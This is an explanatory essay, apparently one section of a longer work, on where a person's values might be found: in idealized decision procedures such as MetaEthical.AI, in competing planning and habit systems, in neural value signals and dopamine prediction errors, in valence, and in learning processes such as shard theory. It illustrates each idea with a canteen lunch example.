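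### What she would choose to value

Ku does not treat people's current preferences as final. People also decide what to value and how to make decisions, and a **higher-order utility function** ranks the possible results of those decisions. The woman who has concluded that eating animals is wrong but still orders the lamb curry has a first-order preference for the curry. She may also have a higher-order preference for wanting what her moral conclusions support, which would favour wanting the cake, the only vegan dish.

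A person's **rational utility function** is the one their decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. The program works this out by simulating all the ways the person might continue from now on. It then combines the utility functions these continuations end up with, giving more weight to continuations that are more likely, better satisfy the person's higher-order standards, and preserve what Ku calls agential identity, meaning that the person hasn't turned into somebody else.

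Suppose the woman has only three possible continuations. The simplest way to combine the weights is to multiply them and then add up the support for each dish.

| Continuation | Meets her standards | Still her | Likelihood | Weight | Favourite dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the ethics through | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | Cake |
| Friends tease her out of it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 | Curry |
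| She carries on as before | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.120 | Curry |

Curry scores higher, at 0.170 to cake's 0.162. If the chance that she thinks the ethics through were 0.25, and the chance of teasing 0.45, cake would score higher, at about 0.203 to 0.165. On this simple version, what she rationally values depends on how likely she is to think the ethics through, which seems wrong. It would make more sense for likelihood to matter only among the continuations in which she reasons well.

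A commenter on the outline asked Ku how to distinguish a distortion from a rational value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in value that does not come from satisfying one's higher-order criteria. Noise, biases and mere associations are likely examples, but they are not part of the definition. Ku first tried to extract the criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for that. Simulating a person means putting them in particular circumstances, which bring their own influences, and the idea of distortion is meant to correct for those influences.

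The definition seems to treat the same kind of cause differently depending on when it occurs. If the woman likes curry because it reminds her of home, the association is part of her starting state, so it is not a distortion, though her own standards could still reject it. If a simulated continuation of her comes to like salad because it reminds her of a holiday, the change is a distortion unless her standards approve of acquiring tastes in this way. The definition needs a starting point, but it is not clear why this should be the moment when somebody models her brain.

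The higher-order criteria can conflict too. Ku likened a criterion that loses such a conflict to an outweighed reason, and would not call it a distortion. Judging whether a criterion is rational means appealing to other criteria, or to the same one if it applies to itself. Ku officially takes no position on what people's criteria are, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments until they fit together. When a commenter objected that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, Ku replied that there are probably no norms that hold for all agents, and that people's criteria would overlap a great deal but not completely.

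In the discussion of the 2021 talk, Ku said that conscious desires and first-order views "don't matter that much" unless people endorse them by the standards they appeal to in reflection. Ku contrasted this with a 2012 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which simulates the whole person and therefore keeps their biases as well as their reasoning. If the map gets the higher-order criteria used in reflection slightly wrong, Ku's method has little else to rely on. Some people may well have hardly any such criteria, though they may still strongly like things, such as curry, without ever having asked whether they should.

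The last step is to combine different people's values. Because two people can use the same word for different things, the program first replaces each person's concepts with what they refer to in the world. A social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ordering, then picks something like a centre of gravity among their rational utility functions. One commenter pointed out that the result depends on how finely the program divides up outcomes. Suppose the distance between two people is the number of pairs of outcomes they rank differently. If one ranks curry over salad over cake and the other ranks salad over curry over cake, the distance is 1. If the program counts salad on a white plate and salad on a blue plate as different outcomes, the distance is 2, though neither person cares about plates. Ku replied that the initial version assumes a division of the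 world into outcomes, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own model.

Ku never meant the program to run as written. By Ku's account, the only step no computer could carry out is calculating Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, and an approximation could replace it. The other steps would still take an absurd amount of computation. A brain with only 20 on–off cells has about a million states, and the number of ways to map these onto two decision states has more than 315,000 digits. Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones. So MetaEthical.AI is best read as a definition of what a practical method should approximate. Ku accepted that a real system would probably have to estimate people's values from ordinary data about them, but thought this still required an accurate idea of what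 to estimate.

### Several procedures in one head

So far the woman has had one decision procedure at a time, but research on learning suggests that people may have several, which can recommend different actions. Muehlhauser's *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) describes three, relying on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan.

In **model-based control**, or planning, the person uses a model of the world to work out where each action would lead and how good the result would be. If the woman hears that the curry is burnt, she can work out that queueing for it would be a mistake.

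**Model-free control** relies on stored results. Actions that were rewarded in the past become more likely, with no record of why they were rewarded. In Dayan's example, an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then somebody poisons the cheese. A purely model-free animal keeps pressing. Researchers often identify this kind of control with habit. The colleague who has curry because he had it yesterday is an extreme case.

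**Pavlovian control** consists of built-in responses, such as approaching food and backing away from threats. These responses are usually helpful but inflexible. In one experiment, food moved away when animals approached it and came closer when they retreated, yet the animals could not help approaching it.

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task to distinguish planning from model-free learning. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, the participant first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen the remaining 30%. The screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

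The informative trials are those in which a symbol leads to the screen it rarely leads to. Suppose a participant thinks the blue and pink screens are both worth 0.5. She picks the symbol that usually leads to blue, gets pink instead, and wins. She now thinks pink is worth 0.7. A model-free learner would raise the value of the symbol she picked, while a planner would favor the other symbol because it leads to pink more often.

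| Method | Symbol that usually leads to blue | Symbol that usually leads to pink |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Model-based | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64 |
| 61% model-free, 39% model-based | 0.645 | 0.555 |

The participants' choices showed signs of both methods. On average, winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the usual screen. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two sets of values, and the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. The last row of the table uses these weights, and it shows that the participant would tend to stick with the symbol that had just led to a win.

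The evidence for this mixture is stronger across the group than for individual participants. The mixture fitted significantly better than a purely model-free account for only 5 of the 17 participants, and better than a purely model-based one for 14. The scans also made it harder to treat the two systems as separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, appeared to reflect both kinds of value, in proportions that matched people's choices.

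Later experiments with the original task kept finding a mixture in healthy adults, but its proportions can change. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* (2012) reran the task almost unchanged and found that L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, shifted people towards planning. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) reported in *When models matter* that the balance also depends on the demands of the environment. Planning earned participants little extra money in the original task, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) noted, so the 39% may partly reflect a sensible unwillingness to make the effort. It seems more natural to treat these weights as part of how a person pursues money than as part of what they value, because otherwise a pill or a better-paid task would change their values.

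A more serious problem is that participants may not have understood the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare replaced the abstract instructions with stories about magic carpets (21 participants) or spaceships (24 participants) that gave a reason for the unusual transitions. In a later article with the same title, they recalled that they had expected the stories to reduce confusion, but not to eliminate all evidence of model-free learning. In their published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they concluded that people with detailed instructions mostly plan.

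A confused planner could look model-free. Suppose the participant who landed on pink concludes that the symbols have swapped screens. She now expects the symbol she picked to lead to pink 70% of the time, which makes it worth 0.64 and the other symbol 0.56. She picks it again, as a model-free learner would, but she is planning correctly from a wrong belief.

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) still described the two-system view as the prevailing theory, but *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) listed several objections: model-free learners can look like planners under some conditions, people can use strategies that are neither, and model-free learning is not quite what psychologists have traditionally meant by habit, which is a response to a stimulus that doesn't depend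 on the outcome. People clearly do have habits, and the animal experiments are separate evidence for them. But the 61% figure is weak evidence that most of an ordinary choice comes from something other than planning.

### The planner's utility function

People's choices break the standard axioms of rational choice, so no utility function fits them exactly. But Muehlhauser suggested that if the inconsistency arises because the three systems are competing, one of them might still have a fairly coherent utility function, hidden by the other two. The best candidate is the model-based system. He thought that on reflection he might accept an extrapolation of its preferences as his values, and reject the other systems as substitutes for planning that need less computation. The result might then be used in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people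 would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully.

The suggestion was tentative, and Muehlhauser noted that nobody knew how the three systems combine or whether the model-based one uses a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the suggestion because it was so convenient, and imagined somebody announcing afterwards, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One commenter had a similar worry about conscience. The part of the mind that does arithmetic might be willing to kill a million people to save a million and ten, and an automatic aversion may be what stops it. Another feared that, if much of people's enjoyment comes from instinct, they would get a world they had planned for but did not enjoy.

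Probably the most damaging question came from a commenter who asked where the model-based system's final goals come from. Planning finds actions that lead to good outcomes, so it needs a prior measure of which outcomes are good. Another commenter made the related point that a method for maximizing utility is not a utility function. Three methods could all maximize the same utility function, and Dayan's chapter allows for this. In the two-step task, planning and model-free learning are both ways of getting money. They differ on which symbol to pick, but that is not evidence about whether they would differ on what is worth having.

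So removing the other two systems might remove only bad estimates, or it might also remove things the person cares about. Suppose the woman always queues at the curry counter and chats there with a friend who serves the food. If she has never thought about why she enjoys lunch, her plans may include only the food, and it would be her habit of going to that counter that preserves the chats. A machine that followed her planning system alone would have a better lunch delivered to her desk, and she would no longer see her friend there.

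MetaEthical.AI would have to describe the habit rather than simply delete it, because the ambition criterion favours a decision algorithm that explains as much of the brain as possible. Suppose the canteen announces that the curry is burnt, and she believes it but joins the curry queue anyway. The state that took her there doesn't behave like a belief about the curry, because the news didn't change it. It isn't much like a preference for burnt curry either, since a few bad lunches would get rid of it. States like this don't obviously fit a description in terms of beliefs and preferences, and much of what people do every day may depend on them.

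## Values as physical signals in the brain

Something in the woman's brain has to produce the state that makes her join the curry queue, whatever we call that state. A neuroscientist could set the decision algorithm aside and look for her values among the physical events that make her act.

Placing values at the implementation level can mean two things. The weaker thesis is that identifiable circuits carry the quantities a decision uses. If her brain follows procedure A, for example, some group of neurons holds the scores of 3, 2 and 1 for curry, salad and cake, and a good enough recording would reveal them. This claim is only about where an algorithm's numbers are stored, so someone who places values at the algorithmic level could accept it.

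The stronger thesis is that values are physical states, such as pleasure, and that running the right algorithm is not enough to have them. The woman could write her three scores on a card and use it to choose the same lunch, but the card would feel no pleasure from the curry. On this view, a machine could copy her decision procedure without having any of her values.

Nearly all the experiments concern the weaker thesis.

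### A common currency for juice

Procedure A can compare any two things that have scores on the same scale, whether they are two dishes or a dish and a nap. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency. They have looked for it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes.

Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham all suggested in the eighteenth century that people choose by computing and comparing subjective values. According to *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020), the first concrete evidence that brains do this came in 2006, when Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The monkeys preferred some juices to others but also preferred larger amounts, so the amounts at which they switched from one juice to the other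 showed how strong their preference was.

Suppose a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. A drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to the monkey, so the value of both juices can be measured in drops of apple. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of cell. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices, chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, and chosen juice cells signal which juice that is.

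| Offer | Offer value cell for grape | Offer value cell for apple | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 2 grape or 8 apple | 6 | 8 | 8 | Apple |

The values these orbitofrontal cells encoded did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on the movement the monkey made to choose it. This made their activity look much more like a score for each good than reward-related activity in other brain areas, which often also depends on the position of a target or the movement towards it.

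Padoa-Schioppa hopes that a signal like this will help explain why people with addiction, depression or schizophrenia consistently make poor choices. In *Does the brain calculate value?*, Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011) pointed out that governments could in principle measure well-being directly and try to maximize it if the signal were also stable within and between people, but doubted that any such signal exists.

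### Dopamine and the prediction error

The other famous value signal concerns learning. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, an agent can keep a value *V* for each situation, which is a forecast of future reward. After each step it compares the forecast with what happened:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here *r* is the reward at this step, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the **prediction error**. The agent then adds a fraction α of the error to *V*(now).

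Suppose entering the canteen has a value of 1.5 for the woman, because she never knows what will be on the menu. Today she walks in and smells fresh curry, a situation with a value of 3. Walking in brings no reward in itself, so if γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1.5 = 1.2. If α is 0.5, the value of entering the canteen rises to 2.1. If she smells curry every day, this value will approach 2.7 and the error will shrink towards zero.

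When there is no next step to consider, the rule computes a running average of past rewards that gives older ones less weight, as Daw shows in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*. If α is 0.5, the latest lunch gets half the weight and the one before it a quarter.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave a lot like δ. They fire in a burst when an animal gets juice it did not expect, stop responding to the juice once a signal reliably predicts it, and pause when the predicted juice fails to arrive. *Reinforcement learning with Marr* (2016) reports that many researchers see reinforcement learning as the "poster child" for Marr's scheme because this finding makes sense at every level.

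| Level | The dopamine finding at this level |
|---|---|
| Computational | The animal's problem is to get as much reward as possible over time |
| Algorithmic | The animal keeps a forecast of reward for each situation and corrects it by the prediction error |
| Implementation | Dopamine neurons fire above or below their usual rate in proportion to the error |

None of these rows contains the woman's values in any obvious way. The prediction error doesn't represent them, because if she has curry every day and it is always as good as she expects, lunch produces no error, even though curry is the dish she likes best. *V* is closer to representing her values, but the formula takes the reward as given. The theory explains how she might learn that the canteen leads to curry, but not why curry is rewarding.

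The levels also match less closely than the table suggests. Gershman (2017) listed dopamine responses that the standard theory does not predict. In sensory preconditioning, for example, an animal learns that two neutral signals go together before either is linked to reward. The prediction error should be zero, but dopamine neurons respond. Their responses also rescale with the range of rewards available. Gershman tried to save the prediction-error theory by reconsidering the computational problem the animal is solving. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviewed the role of these signals in learning associations beyond value. The woman might use the same kind of signal to learn which smell goes with which counter, whether or not she wants anything from either.

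The best-known match between an algorithm and a brain signal has not settled what the signal represents. *Reinforcement learning with Marr* found open questions at all three of Marr's levels, and concluded that researchers should draw inspiration from other levels rather than concentrate on how the levels constrain each other.

### Choosing without values

If a brain follows procedure B, it contains no scores for researchers to find. Vlaev and colleagues sorted theories of choice by whether they require the brain to compute such scores. In value-first theories, the brain calculates the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest value, as in procedure A. In a second group, the brain computes values, but the other options affect an option's value or how much that value influences the choice. In a third group, the brain only compares options, like a pan balance that tips towards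 the heavier object without measuring the weight of either.

Their main example of the third group is decision by sampling. To judge an amount of money, a person compares it with a few amounts that come to mind and counts how many are smaller. Suppose the woman thinks of £10, £20, £30, £50, £80, £120, £150, £180, £400 and £950. Raising a prize from £100 to £200 increases the count from five to eight, while raising it from £900 to £1,000 increases the count from nine to ten. She will seem to care less about each additional pound, as economists usually assume, but only because small sums come to mind more often than large ones.

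It is hard to infer a stable value for pain from what people say they would pay to avoid it. In an experiment that Vlaev and colleagues describe, participants received one electric shock and then said how much they would pay to avoid fifteen more. They offered more to avoid a medium shock when the other recent shocks had been mild than when they had been severe. They also offered about twice as much when they had 80p to spend on that trial as when they had 40p, although the extra 40p hardly changed their wealth.

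Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) is the most direct attack on the idea of neural value signals. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available. This is *r* in the prediction-error formula, not *V*. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it normally does.

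They argue, in part, that animals can learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an actor-critic algorithm, a critic forecasts the reward from each situation, and an actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the forecast. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice available, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

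People sometimes choose this way. In a study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options more often brought a reward, and which of two others less often brought a punishment. When later offered a choice between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second, they tended to take the less punishing one. An occasional reward is better than an occasional punishment, so this makes no sense if they were comparing values, but it does if they had simply learned to pick one option and avoid the other.

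However, the actor-critic example still involves value. The critic forecasts reward, and something has to register that three drops are better than two. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency for rewards, though not one with all the properties economists expect, such as consistency. Their alternative mostly moves the role of value from choosing to learning. The signals that formed the woman's tastes might therefore not be active if someone reads her brain while she picks a dish at the counter.

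### What happens when researchers change the signal

Hayden and Niv also question the evidence from neural recordings. In a 1999 study of monkeys, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A score for the reward should not change with the alternative. Responses were more stable in some later recordings, but Hayden and Niv think that most findings point to a code that depends on the alternatives. Such a code already reflects a comparison between options, so it can hardly supply the values that the brain compares.

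One reply is that neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Because neurons have a maximum firing rate, it is efficient for them to use their full range of rates for whatever values are available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that the firing rate of offer value cells in monkeys rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. Uncorrected, this adaptation would bias choices, but changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, which suggests that a later stage in the circuit corrects for it.

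Range adaptation can explain the 1999 result too. The same reward would get a weak response at the bottom of one range and a strong response at the top of another. Range adaptation is hard to distinguish from a code for preference using recordings alone.

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi and colleagues stimulated the cells, predicting that a weak current would shift choices toward the option whose offers had the wider range of values. Suppose that grape offers range in value from 0 to 10 and apple offers from 0 to 4, and that both groups of offer value cells fire between 0 and 20 times a second. One unit of value then corresponds to 2 spikes a second for grape and 5 for apple. A weak current that adds 2 spikes a second to both groups is like adding 1 unit to grape but only 0.4 to apple, so the monkey should choose grape more often.

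In 96 sessions with two monkeys, a current of 50 microamps tended to shift choices towards the juice with the larger range of values, with a correlation of at least 0.34 between the shift and the difference in range. The correlation was, if anything, stronger, at 0.45 or more, in 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. This suggests that they weren't just defaulting to their usual favourite because the current confused them. In a second experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A stronger current during one offer disrupted its valuation and made them more likely to choose the other.

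Another stimulation study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), found that a weak current could disrupt the comparison without changing the offer values. This suggests that valuing and comparing are separate steps, as in procedure A. These results show that value signals don't merely accompany choices, at least in monkeys choosing between juices. They also count against the idea that offer value cells only register which juice is ahead, because that idea doesn't explain why the shift depends on the range.

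Results from rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and saw no effect on choices between goods (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). They had already found the same for a neighbouring part. The inactivation did disrupt the same rats on another task, so the method was working. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that inactivating a nearby area made mice's choices erratic (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020), and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum to make economic decisions (*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, 2023).

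These studies differ in species, exact brain area and task, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. The signals might also do different jobs. In one multi-step task designed to separate learning from choosing, value signals in rats' orbitofrontal cortex supplied information about expected reward to a learning process elsewhere, rather than driving choice directly. This is close to what one would expect from Hayden and Niv's alternative.

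Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari that the same circuit probably underlies choices between restaurant dishes, election candidates, careers and even spouses. This may be true, but it extrapolates a long way from experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. The monkeys had many trials with two options that differed only in flavour and amount, and such choices are about as favourable to a common currency as any could be. Hayden and Niv argue that many real choices are between things that meet different needs. For example, a very thirsty person offered an orange or a car can choose the orange without assigning a numerical value to the car.

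### What makes a signal a value

A brain cell's firing can match a set of scores that the brain doesn't contain. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a cell in the woman's brain that fires most for curry, less for salad and least for cake. The cell could be storing the scores 3, 2 and 1. But it would fire in the same order if the woman used a version of procedure B that compares every pair of dishes on the menu, and the cell counted how many comparisons each dish wins. On the full menu, curry wins 2, salad 1 and cake 0, so each count is one less than the dish's score, though her brain contains no scores. The cell's firing would distinguish stored scores from counts only when the menu changed.

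| Menu | Salad's score in procedure A | Salad's wins in procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 1 |
| Salad, cake | 2 | 1 |
| Curry, salad | 2 | 0 |

A neural recording measures only a firing rate. Calling that rate a value involves claims about what it represents and how the rest of the brain uses it, which are claims about an algorithm. The same firing could also be described as a count of wins, a measure of attention or preparation to move quickly.

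Honeybees choosing a new home show that a system without values can easily produce signals that look like values. Hayden and Niv describe how scouts inspect sites that differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout typically checks only three or four of these, and does so badly. If the site seems good enough, the scout advertises it, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. An observer would find a weak correlation between a scout's signal and the site's overall value, even though no scout has calculated that value.

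According to the laboratory's own account of the juice experiments, published by Washington University in St. Louis, the researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices and then used it to interpret the neurons' activity. This method is reasonable, but the recordings did not independently reveal what the monkeys valued. Hayden and Niv think there is a more basic problem, because if a neuron's activity always follows preference, nothing distinguishes a value neuron from a preference neuron. To separate them, researchers would need cases in which value and preference differ, and a way to measure value other than through choice.

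Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether orbitofrontal activity represents amounts on a scale. Earlier researchers had trained a computer to recognize from this activity whether a monkey was seeing an offer of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. The computer might have learned four amounts on a scale, or just four different outcomes. If the activity is on a scale, two 0.05 ml offers together should produce a pattern similar to the pattern for one 0.10 ml offer, even if the monkey has never seen the combination. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. The test would show whether the signal adds up as a currency should, which is still a question about the algorithm.

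Researchers also can't assume that a cell represents the same thing from one choice to the next. WashU Medicine reported that orbitofrontal neurons can re-map when circumstances change, which is how a limited number of cells can support an unlimited number of choices. A label that is correct for a neuron when a person chooses between curry and salad might be wrong when she chooses between jobs.

Some people who work on AI alignment hope that neuroscientists can isolate values, or the mechanisms that generate them, in the brain. Much of the problem of giving those values to a machine would then be technical. The juice experiments are somewhat encouraging, but only because the researchers knew in advance what a value would do in that task. Nobody has a comparable account of what a person's loyalty to a friend does in the brain.

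The two sides of the common-currency dispute may also be partly talking about different levels, a possibility Vlaev and colleagues list among their open questions. They point out that people can reliably distinguish about 100 levels of loudness by comparing pairs of tones, and that a researcher can use those comparisons to build a scale that predicts which of two tones a person will judge louder. The scale can be accurate even if the brain only compares tones. Similarly, a utility function could accurately predict the woman's choices even if her brain only compares options.

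### Pleasure and the medium

If the neuroscientists found her scores and the circuit that compares them, a believer in the stronger thesis would say that they had found what makes her choose, but not necessarily what she values. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that economists use "subjective value" for what a person chooses rather than for conscious pleasantness. Hayden and Niv similarly restrict their argument to "wanting" as opposed to "liking". So a common currency in the orbitofrontal cortex would be evidence for the weaker thesis, but not in itself for the stronger one.

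The best argument for the stronger thesis is probably that feelings seem to matter in a way that functions do not. Pain makes people withdraw their hands, but most people would say it is bad because it hurts. If a device that felt nothing replaced the woman and picked curry in all the same circumstances, the canteen would sell just as much curry, but it is hard to see why it would matter whether the device got any.

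Some alignment researchers frame this idea in terms of **valence**, the quality that makes an experience good or bad. They suggest that the brain computes valence as a single currency and uses it to rate most of its decisions and predictions. This would explain how a person can weigh curry against a nap, and it would give neuroscientists something definite to look for. The proposal is also open to all the doubts about whether a single currency exists.

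A further objection is that preferences belong to a higher level of abstraction. At the physical level, events in the woman's brain cause her arm to move. Saying that she *chose* the curry implies that she could have done something else, which is a claim about an agent, and a description of particles contains no agents. Her preferences are regularities in her behaviour as an agent. If valence is an input to the process that produces decisions, it sits at a lower level than her preferences, and calling it her values confuses the two levels. Someone could accept that the brain computes valence and still think that "values" refers, as it usually does, to the whole family of tastes, intentions and ideals.

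A defender of valence can grant most of this and reply that the higher level is not enough on its own, because we also need to know how neurons produce what we recognize as valuing. That is fair, but it shows only that valence is part of the explanation of her values, not that valence is all she values. She enjoys lamb curry and has concluded that eating it is wrong. If her values were simply her pleasures, that conclusion would matter only to the extent that acting on it felt good, and she wouldn't describe it that way.

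Whether a machine could have valence depends on which physical facts matter, and Marr's implementation level covers many of them. A chip that reproduces the connections between a person's neurons, an ordinary computer that simulates them one step at a time, and a living brain in a living body would count as different implementations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious that extends Marr's three levels to five: behavioural, computational, intrinsic causal-structural, organismic and organism–environment. The last three roughly replace Marr's implementation level, although the organism–environment level reaches well beyond a system's physical parts.

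Their subject is consciousness rather than value, but the distinctions carry over if valence is a conscious state. If the pleasure of eating curry depends on the intrinsic causal structure of her brain, the chip might have it, but the ordinary computer might not, because it passes through the same states by a very different physical route. If the pleasure depends on the organismic level, neither would have it without something like a living body. If it depends on the organism–environment level, even a living brain might not have it unless it was engaged with a world.

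Chandaria and colleagues treat theories on which consciousness requires a particular substrate as restrictions on what can realize the other levels, rather than giving them a level of their own. This helps clarify the stronger thesis, because it separates the claim that pleasure needs a certain organization from the claim that it needs neurons. Some defenders of valence think that feedback is the important feature of consciousness, and that a great many things are therefore conscious. They would have little reason to think that pleasure needs neurons, since a machine can have feedback too.

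Researchers do not agree on which level is critical, and the choice matters a great deal. In illustrative calculations for current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtained probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They present this range to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not as an estimate. A machine with the goal of increasing the woman's pleasure would face the same uncertainty once it could simulate her, because it would have to decide whether anyone enjoyed a simulated lunch.

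## Values as products of learning and evolution

The woman had to acquire any pleasure she takes in curry. Her tastes depend on thousands of earlier meals, on who ate with her and on how she felt afterwards. An account of how people acquire their tastes might be much shorter than a list of those tastes, and it might apply to everybody. Some researchers therefore look for values in the processes that form them.

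### Poggio's two extra levels

In 2012 Poggio called the absence of learning from Marr's *Vision* a surprising omission. Marr had described what the brain computes, but not how a child or a species comes to compute it. Poggio proposed a longer list, from top to bottom:

1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Hardware, including circuits and cells

Poggio's main reason was that a learning algorithm and its starting assumptions may explain more than the details of what somebody learns. Engineers who know how to train a machine to recognize objects can build one without knowing which features it will end up using. Similarly, anyone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand the particular learning algorithm. He admitted that this was often an oversimplification, and thought full understanding still required every level.

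A learner's starting assumptions affect how much experience it needs. Poggio estimated that changes in position, size and rotation give a single object about 100 million distinguishable images. A learner that treats these images as unrelated might need about that many examples to recognize one face, while a learner whose representation ignores such changes might need only one. He thought people could not learn as well as they do without a huge stock of prior knowledge from evolution.

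Poggio also wanted to reconnect the levels. He and Reichardt had argued in 1976 that researchers should study a nervous system at all its levels simultaneously, and he thought this point had almost disappeared from the version he wrote with Marr. He held that a good theory of vision should predict computations, algorithms and cell behavior, describe how circuits learn from experience, and suggest how they could have evolved. By the same standard, a theory of the woman's values would have to cover her ranking of dishes, her procedure, her neurons, what she learned in childhood and how her ancestors evolved.

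Poggio printed two objections with his paper. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it belongs beside Marr's three levels, not above them. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm, and could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the level of learning or evolution. He thought that adding these levels would radically change what "level" means. Poggio accepted that other arrangements might be more logical, but defended his own as a record of what scientists now count as understanding.

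Nishihara's arrangement seems better for values. Learning to rank dishes is a different task from ranking them, and all three of Marr's levels apply to it, as the dopamine research illustrates. Poggio's additions explain how the woman's brain came to be as it is, rather than describing more abstractly what it does now.

In his paper, Poggio dismissed deep learning networks, which have many layers of simple connected units, as probably "just a distraction". That judgment has dated badly. By 2021 he cited great progress in language processing and reported that engineers saw such networks as a possible route to intelligent machines. He still doubted that they explain the brain, partly because backpropagation, the usual way of training them, is almost certainly biologically implausible.

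Deep networks also made it easier to say what a description at the learning level should contain. Richards and colleagues, in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), proposed explaining both artificial networks and brains by three components. The objective function scores how well the network is doing, the learning rule determines how its connections change, and the architecture is the arrangement of its units and connections. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had already suggested that the brain has many objectives, which differ between brain areas and change as a person develops. If so, there may be no single objective that could be called the person's purpose.

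*Beyond the reducing valve* adds training data as a fourth component. It also cites a large comparison in which networks with different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. So a network's resemblance to a brain is weak evidence that they share an objective.

### What genes can specify

On the corresponding view of values, people share a fairly compact process for forming them. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. The commenter's reason was that people have roughly 25,000 genes but 100 trillion synapses.

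Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in a series of essays in 2022, is one version of this view. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, they take values to be influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Suppose a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles, which her brain registers as rewarding. The thoughts that led to the joke, and similar thoughts, become more likely. After enough such events she has a "friendship shard", which pushes her towards spending time with her friend when the friend is nearby. Her values are all her shards together, and different shards can conflict.

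In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner also argued that genes cannot specify most values directly. Suppose engineers want an AI system to care about trees. The system will form a concept of trees during training, but the engineers can't predict where in the network it will be, so they can't write code in advance that finds it and counts the trees. Similarly, genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, because the brain learns the concept of death and the concept's location isn't predictable. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

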